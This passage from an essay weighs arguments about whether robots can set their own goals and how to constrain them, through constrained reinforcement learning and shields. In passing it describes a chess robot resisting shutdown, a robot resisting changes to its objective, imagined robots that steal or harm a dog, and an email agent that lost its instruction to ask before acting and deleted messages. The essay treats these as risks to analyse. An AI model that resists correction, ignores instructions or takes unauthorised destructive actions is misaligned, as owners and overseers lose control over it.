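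Dennis also doubts that an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines a machine that permanently seeks the good of humanity. It makes paper clips while people are short of them, then turns to something else people need once it judges there are enough. She expects Totschnig to deny that this machine is fully autonomous, because its final goal never changes. She replies that philosophers haven't agreed on what autonomy is, and that many people would call a machine this flexible fully autonomous. They might, but the machine still wouldn't be deciding its own final goal, so this part of her disagreement with Totschnig is largely about what "autonomy" means.

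Totschnig considers some accounts on which a machine could not alter its values once it had them, because values are objective facts or part of being rational. He would still call such a machine fully autonomous, even though its values limit what it can choose. In each of his accounts the machine discovers or develops its values for itself, but Dennis finds it unclear whether Totschnig thinks this is necessary. If people can supply the values instead, a machine could be fully autonomous and still keep to ethical limits that people chose.

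Dennis's proposal depends on people specifying those values accurately, and she acknowledges that researchers don't yet understand well how to do this. Most systems that represent values use them to rule options out. In one design by Ronald Arkin and colleagues, a component can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target if attacking it would break the laws of war. Dennis sees no reason in principle why values couldn't also lead a machine to take up new goals. Her proposal also assumes that an agent can be autonomous even if somebody else gave it its values, which some philosophers deny.

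### The history argument

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that a robot with every relevant capacity may still lack autonomy because of how it acquired its capacities and values. They imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects on its values and adopts the ones supported by the best reasons. Granting all this in advance avoids the usual exchange, in which critics of robot autonomy name a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation.

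One argument on this question relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about two professors. Ann does philosophy for twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers who give Beth the same values and erase the competing ones. Beth now works Ann's hours, loves doing so, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it.

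The two women are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, but Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. It follows that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. Checking only whether Beth now identifies with her desires would leave out what the dean did to her.

Mele calls a value or preference practically unsheddable if the agent's psychology leaves her no way to get rid of it or greatly weaken it, even indirectly. It is compelled if she can't shed it and it arose in a way that bypassed her control over her own mental life. An agent who arranges the compulsion herself is an exception. For instance, a smoker who hires a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes may still hold that attitude authentically. Mele also counts values as compelled if a devil creates an agent with those values already in place and unsheddable, even though the agent had no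 control to bypass.

Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineers stand to robots roughly as the devil stands to this creature. A robot without an objective would do nothing, not even learn. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward function. Engineers write it, the robot can't get rid of it, and it guides everything the robot goes on to learn. The reward function is therefore a compelled attitude, and behaviour that results from it isn't autonomous, even when it surprises the engineers. The kitchen robot will drop glass-stacking once it stops improving at it, but it can't stop pursuing improvement. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reaches a similar conclusion without Mele's theory, arguing that AI systems pursue goals but depend on the human goals in their design. All three infer that robots can't be morally responsible for what they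 do.

People don't choose their genes or parents either, so one could object that being engineered need not prevent a robot from having goals of its own. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only some kinds of outside influence are a problem, and they consider engineering closer to brainwashing than to growing up. They describe a boy whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to share his values. The boy becomes a mercenary, but after a few years of killing he begins to feel uneasy, gives up nearly everything he believed in and ends as a peace activist. Despite his harsh upbringing, he was able to abandon the values it had given him.

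A weakness of this answer is that, by Mele's test, people have compelled attitudes too. Thirst and the aversion to pain are in place before a child has any control over her mental life, and hardly anyone can shed them. Hakli and Mäkelä note that compulsion doesn't need an agent behind it, so evolution can compel people just as engineers can compel robots. If people are autonomous anyway, that is presumably because they can revise enough of their other values, as the mercenary did. A robot that kept a built-in drive to learn but could question and revise the rest of its aims would be in much the same position. Today's robots can't do this, which seems a better reason to deny them autonomy than the fact that somebody engineered them. Even a robot that could would differ from a child in degree, because a child has many drives that conflict, while a single score may govern everything a robot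 practises.

The story of Beth is also persuasive in large part because the dean erased her considered way of life. A new robot has no earlier values for its makers to erase, so it is more like the devil's creature than like Beth, and many people will feel less sure about the creature. Hakli and Mäkelä present their conclusion cautiously, as support for a common intuition about robots rather than as proof.

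If they are right, Dennis's proposal fails, because values that people install and the robot can't remove are compelled. But the robot's drive to learn is also compelled, so removing the rule about glasses would make the robot break more glasses without making it more autonomous.

### The embodiment argument

In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2005), Willem Haselager separates the question of whether an agent chooses its goals from the question of what makes those goals its own. On the second question, he argues that a goal belongs to a system because the system continually works to keep its body stable.

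The idea has a long history in artificial life, the field that tries to build or simulate lifelike systems. Many of its researchers draw on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living cell as a system that produces itself. The cell's chemistry makes a membrane, which holds that chemistry together. When a system's own activity creates and maintains it in this way, the condition is called constitutive autonomy.

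The argument that a robot cannot have goals of its own starts from the premise that a goal is a system's own only if the system has something at stake in reaching it. Only a system that has to keep itself going, and can fail to, has anything at stake. A bacterium falls apart if it finds no sugar, whereas a robot's factory-built body stays intact even if the robot does nothing all year. On this view, the robot's success matters only to its owner, so the robot has no goals of its own.

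A robot's need to recharge its battery resembles hunger, but it doesn't qualify as a goal of the robot's own. The robot stops work to recharge when its battery runs low because its designers wrote that rule, as they would write any other task. Nor does a robot die when its battery is flat. Its parts and skills stay intact until somebody plugs it in. The need would come closer to qualifying if losing power destroyed something the robot had built up for itself, such as everything it had learned, because recharging would then preserve the results of its own activity. Even this robot wouldn't make or repair its own parts, so it would still fall short on a strict reading of constitutive autonomy.

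Like a bacterium, Omohundro's chess robot tries to survive. It resists being unplugged because it can't win games while it is off, so its survival is a subgoal of winning at chess. The same is true of a robot that recharges so that it can finish putting away the mugs. On the embodiment view, a living thing's particular goals serve its survival instead.

Humans are a problem for the view that a being's own goals must serve its survival. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* points out that humans, who know that they will die, can put other goals ahead of survival and can even choose death. A hunger striker's cause is surely her own, although it is killing her. A defender could reply that only a being that maintains itself can have goals of its own, but that some of those goals may endanger it. This fits the hunger striker, but the defender still needs a reason to think that a machine that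 doesn't maintain itself could never care about anything, since her case shows that a being can care about a goal that doesn't help it stay alive.

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) does not require a living body for goals. It holds that a system has a goal insofar as it keeps comparing its predictions with what happens and adjusts itself to bring the two together. The kitchen robot easily meets that standard, as would a heating controller that learns how long the house takes to warm up and switches on in time for breakfast. The account gives a workable sense in which machines have goals, but it doesn't address Haselager's question about whose goals they are.

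In her 2026 talk *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson is more dismissive, calling the idea of robots that determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". She has designed control systems for robots and other agents since the 1990s, and in her designs autonomy comes from plans that set the robot's priorities. She cites a pilot study of a humanoid robot in which people who could see more of how it worked understood it better and rated it as less autonomous. However, the study measured people's impressions, which don't determine whether a robot can select its own practice tasks, as several laboratory robots do. If Bryson means that no robot decides its own final goals, the systems researchers have built so far support her claim. She also has a political concern that companies use AI to blur who is accountable for it.

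### The kitchen robot on each view

Suppose the owner comes home to two broken wine glasses and wants to make protecting glass one of the robot's goals. According to the finality argument, stacking was only a subgoal of learning, so the robot will give it up as soon as something else promises more progress. But a robot intelligent enough to foresee how changing its learning-progress score would affect its learning would have a reason to resist that change. The present robot will not resist, because it is unaware that it has a score.

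Totschnig would not call this robot fully autonomous, since it understands little beyond kitchens. A successor with a general understanding of the world might question the purpose of all its practice, and of not breaking the glasses. Dennis leaves open a happier outcome, in which the owner or the manufacturer gives that successor a lasting concern for other people's belongings and it decides for itself how to spend its time.

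For Hakli and Mäkelä, that concern would not be the robot's own, just as the stacking wasn't, and making the robot cleverer wouldn't help if it still couldn't get rid of what its makers had built in. Haselager's view requires a machine whose body would decay unless the robot looked after it. Such a robot might avoid broken glass for its own sake, because splinters damage its wheels, and still not care about the price of the glasses. Bryson would focus on the company that sold the robot, whose engineers chose a score that rewards practice and doesn't count breakages, rather than on the robot itself.

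## The argument that self-set goals and human constraints conflict

After losing two wine glasses, the owner of the kitchen robot might forbid it to touch the rest. A philosopher could object that a robot under her orders isn't autonomous, because any constraint imposed from outside abolishes autonomy. An engineer could object that no list of rules will keep up with a robot that keeps finding new things to do, so the more freedom it has to set its goals, the less assurance people have about what it will do. People often treat these conceptual and practical claims as one, although either could be right without the other. A robot might fail to be autonomous because it obeyed every rule, and it could still be very hard to write rules for a machine that no philosopher would call autonomous.

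### Whether a constraint takes autonomy away

Some arguments that sound like the conceptual claim are about goals rather than constraints. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems are autonomous, partly because the systems stay within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". Like Hakli and Mäkelä, they object to where the system's goals came from. A ban on touching glasses, by contrast, leaves the robot free to pursue any goal that doesn't involve glasses. The conceptual claim needs an argument that a limit like this is enough to remove autonomy.

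Ryan Tonkens made a version of this argument in 2009 as a challenge to machine ethics, the field that tries to build robots that behave morally. White sets out Tonkens's reasoning in *Autonomous Reboot*. For Kant, a moral agent has to be rational and free, and Tonkens takes this to mean that it must be able to act wrongly. Machine ethicists want a robot that never acts wrongly. Tonkens concludes that such a robot "would not possess free will", because its programmed rules would determine everything it did. One of his examples is a military robot that cannot hold its fire once it receives a sound order to shoot.

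Tonkens thinks machine ethicists would violate Kant's ethics by building a truly Kantian robot, because they would be making a being with dignity for their own use, and Kant forbids treating such a being merely as a means. They would also owe it rights and a standing like a person's, which Tonkens assumes they don't want to grant. White answers that people should build such robots and grant them those rights. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* is closer to Tonkens's view, arguing that a robot can experience the moral law as an "ought" only if it is able to break that law, so people cannot morally want robots to be genuine moral agents.

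A convincing imitation of morality might be enough for an owner who just wants her glasses intact. The University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* describes Sanwoolu's view that AI systems aren't moral agents, but that people could make them behave as a Kantian human would. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, hold that robots can't meet Kant's standard and that it is permissible to prevent them from ever becoming moral persons.

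Tonkens's argument doesn't establish the conceptual claim in any case. It concerns a robot whose rules determine everything it does, whereas a robot that must keep off the wine glasses can still choose among thousands of other activities, and could do wrong in many of them. Tonkens also assumes Kant was not a compatibilist, meaning someone who thinks an action can be free even though earlier causes determined it. Without that assumption, even a thoroughly programmed robot might be free.

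Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, do without the assumption and reach the opposite conclusion, that a truly autonomous machine cannot act unethically. They think AI researchers have confused autonomy with independence, which is only freedom from outside control. An independent care robot, left to find its own way of making dinner, might put its owner's cat in the microwave. To show what independence lacks, they describe a child who says that 2 + 2 is 5 and defends this as his autonomous choice. An autonomous choice needs a rational basis, and from there they argue as follows:

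1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. An autonomous action therefore cannot be unethical.

The first step is that the same behaviour can have two explanations. When someone holds her breath to stop hiccups, her neurons caused it, but she also had a reason. A mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation, so it isn't an action. On this view, a robot could be autonomous even if its circuits determined everything it did, provided it also had reasons. A neural network's output doesn't count as a reason, since it is only a cause of the robot's behaviour.

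For the third step, Hooker and Kim use a principle adapted from Kant. An agent's reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acts the same way. A lie told for convenience fails this test, because if everyone lied for convenience, nobody would believe the lies and they would stop being convenient. Office workers in Amsterdam told the police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was. Their lie passes the test because its purpose was to avoid giving the family away, which would have worked even if the police had come to disbelieve everyone in their position. A second principle forbids interfering with other agents' plans. A robot may still pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't seen, because her plan was to cross if no car was coming.

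The claim that unethical behaviour always lacks a coherent explanation seems doubtful. Anybody can understand why a thief takes a wallet, even if his reason would no longer make sense if everyone acted on it. The conclusion also depends heavily on how Hooker and Kim define autonomy. If a clever robot steals, they can say that it was merely independent rather than autonomous, but that doesn't help the victim. They openly describe their contribution as a better concept rather than an engineering solution, and they don't claim that anyone can or should build a truly autonomous machine.

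Even a robot that met their standard would ignore some of the limits its owner wanted. They discuss a nursing-home patient who refuses her medicine and doesn't want the robot to tell the nurses. In the simplest version of the case, the robot may tell them, because her wish for secrecy is only a desire and not a plan of action. The same reasoning applies to many household rules, which are also only preferences. An owner who would rather not have a robot in her bedroom gives it no reason to stay out unless its presence would disrupt something she plans to do.

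People who obey the law are a more familiar counterexample to the conceptual claim. A driver who stops at every red light still decides where she is going and why. Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, thinks there is a conflict even here. He holds that an autonomous person may do what somebody tells her, but never because he told her. On a sinking ship, for example, an autonomous passenger may follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would be dangerous, and she would do the same if everybody were following another passenger's orders. If she complies just because he is the captain, she gives up her autonomy on that question, as patients do when they accept whatever treatment a doctor prescribes. Wolff admits that giving up autonomy in this way is sometimes reasonable.

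Even Wolff's view, which is about as strict as any, allows an autonomous agent to comply with rules if she has her own reasons. Reath (1998) adds in *Normative dimensions of autonomy* that the usual accounts of autonomy let people take on binding obligations after reflection. *Responding to Robert Wolff's In Defense of Anarchism* likewise finds no conflict when a person obeys the state out of her own conviction. The idea predates Kant. Rousseau defined moral freedom as "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

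Today's robots have no convictions about the rules they follow, so this reply doesn't show that they are autonomous. For them a rule is more like a locked door, which limits a person's freedom but leaves her autonomy intact. The conceptual claim is therefore not true in general. A constraint threatens autonomy when it replaces the agent's judgement about what to pursue, and a ban on entering one room doesn't do that.

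A robot that behaves like Wolff's passenger should still worry its owner, because she follows the captain's orders only as long as she agrees with them. An owner who wants assurance may well prefer a robot that stays out of the bedroom even if it comes to disagree with the rule.

### The practical dilemma

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, described a tension between creativity and control in programs that keep producing new things without a fixed objective. They compare two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what each scientist works on and who may know about it, and progress is slow. They left open whether designers could get most of the benefit with little of the risk. For a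 robot that sets its own goals, the worry becomes a dilemma:

1. A useful robot needs goals that nobody foresaw.
2. Unforeseen goals lead the robot into situations for which nobody wrote rules.
3. Constraints written in advance will therefore either block useful goals or miss harmful ones.

Rolf and Crook (2016) illustrate this conflict with two cases in *What if*. In one, the owner of a household robot asks it to fetch some money from the cash machine at the bank. Its designers never expected it to leave the house, so it has to set itself new subgoals, such as crossing the road, queuing and using the machine. It may have no concept of possession, because at home it picked up whatever its owner wanted. If the machine doesn't dispense the money, the robot might see nothing wrong with stealing it instead.

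In the other case, the robot acts without an order. It notices that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner and decides to please her by stopping the barking. It misjudges what its actions will do, or how much a dog's life matters, and injures or kills the animal.

Rolf and Crook conclude that simple rules won't work, for three reasons. Foreseeing every circumstance in which a robot might form a new goal is as hard as listing all its goals beforehand, which is what designers were trying to avoid. Simple rules also give poor guidance when every option does some harm. And as designers add rules to cover more circumstances, the rules start to contradict each other. Rolf and Crook would instead have robots learn norms from the people around them. They admit that no example can prove their point, since anyone who can describe a case could have written a rule for it.

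### Whether useful robots need unforeseen goals

Minai (2025) gives the boldest defence of the first premise in *Bounded Alignment*, which contrasts safety attributes with performance attributes. Safety attributes include obedience, reliability, honesty and transparency. The thirteen performance attributes include creativity, imagination, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue goals that the machine generates itself. Minai argues that a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all thirteen, because without them it would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. But on this view, a machine with enough imagination to handle a crowded restaurant also has enough to deceive and disobey, so designers have to give up some safety to get a useful machine.

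The list seems too long even for machines with general intelligence, which are Minai's subject. It includes exceptional abilities that humans lack, and human waiters do their jobs without them. Robots already carry trays with very few of the thirteen items on the list. A robot attendant in a nursing home does need to improvise, for example by moving a chair to reach a patient who has dropped her blanket, but it doesn't need to take up projects of its own between patients.

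Researchers who work on open-ended robots make a more modest case. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) say that learning without an assigned task is far from what applied robotics requires, because companies mostly build robots for a specific purpose. They expect such learning to be useful where people can't fully specify the task or don't know the surroundings in advance. The first premise is therefore plausible for a general household helper but weak for a robot with one job. Restricting a robot to assigned tasks wouldn't remove the danger, though, because a robot assigned to fetch the money could still adopt stealing it as a new subgoal.

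### Which rules cover goals that nobody foresaw

The second premise assumes that a rule has to anticipate the situation it applies to. Many rules don't. Let *x*ₜ(*p*) be the robot's position at time *t* if it follows plan *p*, and let *B* be the bedroom. A keep-out zone requires that

*x*ₜ(*p*) ∉ *B* for every time *t*.

The formula doesn't include the plan's goal, so whoever wrote the rule didn't have to foresee what the robot would be doing. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls requirements like this invariant goals, which a system must maintain continuously, and contrasts them with transient goals such as reaching a destination. For example, a self-driving car changes its destination several times a day but has to avoid collisions on every trip.

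"Do not steal" doesn't mention a goal either, so it is no less general. It is harder because a robot needs more knowledge to apply it. Taking milk from the owner's fridge is fine, but taking it from the neighbour's fridge is theft unless she has agreed. In a shop the robot has to pay, except for free samples. Each new activity can raise an ownership question the robot has never met, whereas the question of whether it is in the bedroom stays the same. The constraints people might want in a home differ a good deal in how much a robot must know to apply them.

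| Constraint | What the robot has to know | Does it work for a new goal as written? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the bedroom | Its own position | Yes |
| Keep the arm below a set speed and force | How fast the arm moves and how hard it pushes | Yes |
| Halt when somebody presses the button | Whether the button is down | Yes |
| Leave the guest's bag alone | Which bag is the guest's | Yes, once the robot can recognise the bag |
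| Don't break the glasses | Which things are glass and what its movements will do to them | Partly, because new activities bring new ways to break them |
| Don't hurt animals | What hurts an animal and what its actions will lead to | Partly, for the same reason |
| Don't steal | Who owns a thing and whether they would agree | Only if the robot can judge ownership in the new setting |
| Respect people's privacy | What they would mind its seeing or repeating | Only if it understands the people involved |

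Engineers can enforce the limits at the top of the table with formal safety filters, which check each movement before the robot makes it. These limits also have loopholes. A robot barred from the bedroom could still roll a ball into it and break a lamp. The limit can also block a useful goal, because it would keep the robot out even if the owner fell in the bedroom and called for help. But she can foresee that drawback when she sets the limit and decide whether to accept it.

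### Where the dilemma still holds

A boundary around the owner's property would have protected the neighbours' dog even if nobody had thought about barking. It would also have prevented the theft, but only by keeping the robot from going to the bank. For the robot to run the errand without stealing, somebody has to give it a rule about property, and it has to understand the rule well enough to apply it at a cash machine. The dilemma is real for harms like theft that depend on what people own, expect or have agreed to, but much weaker for harms that people can prevent by limiting the robot's location, speed and force.

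Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that the problem gets worse with time. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn from. However much she knows today, it will eventually produce something harder for her to predict. They write *M*ₜ for what the observer has learned by time *t* and *h*(*A*) for the harm that a product *A* would do. Her estimate of the risk is then

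*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ],

the harm she expects given what she knows. She accepts the product if this is no higher than some threshold ε. A certificate of safety can fail because tomorrow's product may be below the threshold while next year's is above it.

However, this doesn't follow from the definition of novelty. Unpredictable behaviour isn't always harmful, and a robot could surprise its owner every day for years without going into the bedroom. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their discussion of human values, since their condition for losing alignment doesn't follow from novelty alone. The argument does apply to safeguards that rely on something the robot can't do yet. Glasses on a high shelf are safe until it learns to climb on a stool, and a closed door works until it learns to use handles. A rule about where the robot may go doesn't stop working in this way,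 provided the robot can't unlearn it. Minai thinks good behaviour built in at the factory could fade as a machine keeps learning, which is a reason to keep important limits outside the part that learns.

Sheth and colleagues report a case involving OpenClaw, a software agent rather than a robot, which was sorting a user's email under an instruction to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Better foresight wouldn't have helped, because the instruction was a good one and covered the case exactly, but it needed to be stored where the agent couldn't lose it.

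Sheth and colleagues also claim that designers can't maximise speed, novelty and safety together, and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They infer this from the nature of open-ended systems and don't measure it. A single limit may restrict the robot very little. For example, a keep-out zone deprives it only of what it would have learned in one room. An owner who wants protection against every harm she can't specify loses much more, because the safest policy is then to forbid anything she hasn't approved, which rules out most of what a self-directed robot is for. Sheth and colleagues would allow more exploration in art and games than in robotics, where failures can be severe or irreversible.

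### Accepting imperfect alignment

If people can't rule out every harm in advance, they need some way to decide how much to tolerate. Minai proposes bounded alignment, in which a machine's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily the best possible. The name comes from bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers settle for good enough. Minai would expect no more of an intelligent machine than of well-behaved people and trained animals. To meet this standard, its makers should teach it values from the start of its training, before it learns more complex ways to misbehave, much as owners house-train a puppy early.

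A robot whose actions are "almost always" acceptable can still fail often. If it takes 2,000 separate actions a day and 99.9% of them are acceptable, it does two unacceptable things every day. The standard also doesn't distinguish between a chipped mug and a dead dog, and actions acceptable to "almost everyone" could be unacceptable to the same person every time, such as the neighbour.

Van Lier and colleagues deal with these gaps more carefully. They too think that full alignment is impossible. They doubt that anyone can build genuine moral agents, and point out that such agents might have values different from ours anyway, especially if they were autonomous. The alternative is to teach or program a set of values into the robot, which they say faces four challenges:

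- Authority selection. Not everyone can take part in choosing the values, so somebody has to have the right to choose for the rest.
- Value selection. A short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one is likely to contain conflicts.
- Genuine value change. People's values change over time, and the robot's may not change with them.
- Technical realisation. Engineers may be unable to convey the values to a robot with all their exceptions and background assumptions.

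These are good reasons to think that no robot will match everyone's values all the time. The last one describes a difficulty that engineers could reduce, so it doesn't show that alignment is impossible in theory. None of them shows that a particular limit must fail. For example, people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that the robot should stay out of the bedroom.

A closer match may not be enough either, because a robot could share its owner's values in almost every respect and still learn one thing that nobody would tolerate. Van Lier and colleagues therefore look at residual risk, the risk that remains after people have taken the available precautions. They compare it to the risk in a playground, where children will fall whatever the designers do, so the designers keep the climbing frames low, put soft ground underneath and remove sharp edges.

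They consider the residual risk acceptable if it meets three conditions. First, it has to be limited, which depends on how likely and severe the harm is, who is exposed, whether anyone can undo it and whether small harms might add up. Frequent breakages could be acceptable if they are cheap to repair, while a small chance of a catastrophe might not be. Second, the risk has to be justified. A robot that endangers very few people may still be unacceptable if those few are all cleaners who had no say. Third, the assessment has to remain modifiable as circumstances change. For example, playground equipment that used to be safe now sometimes burns children because summers have become hotter.

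### Introducing a robot in stages

To meet these conditions, van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in four stages, as a social experiment that people can change or stop.

1. System alignment. Developers make the robot reliable and make its appearance match its abilities. Eyes that can't see should go, because they mislead people about what it will notice.
2. Context alignment. Experts on the intended setting list what could go wrong there. They approve the robot, reject it or send it back for changes, and they may also adapt the surroundings to suit it.
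3. Normative alignment. The robot works in an organisation such as a museum or a hospital, in a small area at first. The people there identify the learned behaviour they don't want and phase it out. The result is an authorised envelope, a boundary around what the robot may learn.
4. Individual alignment. Private buyers can have the robot, within that envelope and for approved uses only.

The approach borrows from the way people live with animals. Nobody can predict exactly what a dog will do, but its body, its past and its surroundings limit what it could do, so people can prepare. Van Lier and colleagues want robots' behaviour to have similar limits, even if it can't be predicted exactly. They would also adopt some of the rules for pets, requiring licences for some robots and allowing a team to remove a dangerous one from a home, as authorities do with aggressive dogs.

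Robots differ from dogs in ways that weaken the comparison. Minai, who also compares machines with trained animals, thinks people understand animals largely because the two share the same biology and many of the same drives, and that an intelligent machine would be much harder to understand. Minai also expects machines to be able to copy their minds easily. If a dog learns to open the fridge, only one household is affected, but a robot could pass the skill to every other robot of its model overnight. A robot's body still limits it as a dog's does, which is another reason to rely on limits to its reach, speed and strength.

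The envelope also raises the practical dilemma again. Suppose the kitchen robot spends a year in a hotel, where the staff train it not to open guests' luggage or practise with the glassware. The staff then draw up an envelope of constraints for a home that none of them has seen, and they may never have had a barking dog next door, for example. If they allow the robot to learn only what they have already approved, it will be safe but rather limited. If they allow more, they may overlook a risk. Still, after watching the robot for a year, they should be able to draw up a better envelope than its designers could have written at their desks. Van Lier and colleagues have not tested the framework, and they don't explain how the envelope would restrict what a robot learns, which is itself a hard technical problem.

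### Who decides what is acceptable

Different people make the decision at each stage. Developers judge whether the robot is reliable enough, and a group of regulators, practitioners, ethicists and others judges whether it suits a setting. The people in the organisation judge its behaviour, and the private owner then uses it within the limits they set. Van Lier and colleagues note that European law already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, but does not fully settle how they should do so.

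Van Lier and colleagues object to value alignment by asking who may choose for everyone. The same objection applies to their own proposal, because somebody has to appoint the experts and decide whose complaints count. They leave open who would oversee the stages and what laws would enforce them. Their proposal does at least narrow the question. A group deciding whether a robot may handle glassware in a hotel doesn't need a theory of value that the whole world could accept, and it can change its mind later.

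Public acceptance of a robot doesn't make its risks ethically acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues draw this distinction, following the philosopher Behnam Taebi. People may put up with a robot because nobody told them about the danger or because they have no alternative. The owner of the kitchen robot can accept the loss of her own glasses, but she can't accept a risk to the dog on the neighbours' behalf. They didn't buy the robot and may not know that it learns. Unless the experts consider people like them at the second stage, nobody will ask them until after an accident, when a revised assessment would be too late to protect the dog.

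## Limits on action that hold whatever the goal

Van Lier and colleagues leave open how an authorised envelope would restrict what a robot learns. One engineering answer is to let the robot pick its own goals but check its actions against limits that apply whatever the goal. There are several ways to do this, and the strength of the guarantee depends on what engineers assume about the robot and its surroundings.

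### A budget for harm

In a Markov decision process, the usual model for reinforcement learning, a robot in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a certain probability. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for doing something unwanted. According to *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the cost can simply mark unsafe states, or it can vary with the robot's distance from a limit. Let *r*ₜ be the reward and *c*ₜ the cost at step *t*. The robot looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises

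E[Σₜ γᵗ*r*ₜ] while keeping E[Σₜ γᵗ*c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

Here E means the average over many episodes, *d* is the budget, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later steps count for less.

Suppose each collision counts as 1, γ is 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode, where an episode is one evening of practice. The robot may then have about 10 collisions in 1,000 evenings. The budget limits only the average, so all ten could happen in one evening or each on a different one. If γ is 0.99, a collision 200 steps into the evening counts as only 0.13, so the same budget would allow about 75 such collisions.

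A budget is stricter than the penalty for broken glasses in the earlier formula, because extra reward never justifies exceeding it. But the robot may use the whole budget if that earns more reward. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a budget of zero works as a hard constraint, so the robot should never enter a state that has any cost.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) observes that the standard algorithms all limit an average. Other methods limit the probability of a violation or the damage in each state, which would better suit an owner with one irreplaceable vase. One common type of algorithm finds a suitable penalty weight λ by trial and error, raising it while the robot is over the limit and lowering it when the robot is under. A robot that learns this way on real glasses will usually break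 some before λ is right.

The guarantee applies only to the policy the robot found for one reward. A robot that sets its own goals needs a new policy for each new goal, and each of those policies has to meet the budget too.

### Robots that explore under a constraint

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) applied a safety constraint to every skill the robot learned. The robot, a four-legged Unitree A1, had to discover many different ways of walking without being given a list of gaits. The researchers defined safe states by hand as those in which the robot is upright, and wrote a cost function that is above zero only outside them. For each gait, the expected total cost had to stay at zero or below. The robot chose its next gait to practise from a store that accepted only behaviour recorded in safe states, so the constraint also influenced what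 it practised.

The physical robot learned from five hours of its own experience. In simulation, its gaits covered four times as much of the range of possible joint angles as those from two comparison methods. This variety helped when the researchers disabled parts of its legs. On the physical robot, the method did better than the others in three of five kinds of damage, with two runs of each. In simulation, it did worse when whole legs failed. The researchers rewarded the robot for moving forward, so it chose only how to walk. The constraint limits total cost, so if safe states have negative costs, a long time upright could offset a short fall.

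A robot that seeks out whatever it understands least has more reason to go somewhere dangerous. The learner in *ActSafe* (2024) explores this way because its intrinsic reward is its uncertainty about how its surroundings will respond. The paper proves that the learner can explore safely if those responses meet certain mathematical conditions, roughly that they vary smoothly. A version for more complicated systems uses the same ideas without the proof, and it outperformed the alternatives on most tasks. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support* describes simpler problems with a single decision, where a safe learner starts with actions known to be safe and adds others as its estimates improve. A kitchen robot could similarly begin with slow movements over an empty counter.

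Designers may not be able to define the safe states. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) instead uses people's preferences between behaviours to guide a learner that invents its own skills. In most of the simulated environments, which included rooms with hazards to avoid, the learner found skills that matched what people wanted. But this depends on one setting. When the researchers made it negative, the learner found skills that people would object to.

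### Shields built from a rule

Engineers can also keep the limit separate from the program that learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a program called a shield that checks every action before it happens. They build the shield from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as what must be true always or at the next step.

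One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, its inflow valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. With steps of one second, part of the rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which means that whenever the valve closes, it stays closed for the next two seconds as well. The shield is built in four steps:

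1. Designers write a simplified model of what can happen. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out.
2. Software combines the rule and the model into a game. One player picks any event that the model allows, and the other picks the controller's action. The game for the tank has 602 states.
3. The software finds every state from which the controller can keep to the rule forever, whatever the other player does.
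4. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could take the system out of those states.

The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, so a tank at 94 litres might reach 100 before the valve is allowed to close. The 93-litre limit follows from the rule and the model, so nobody had to work it out.

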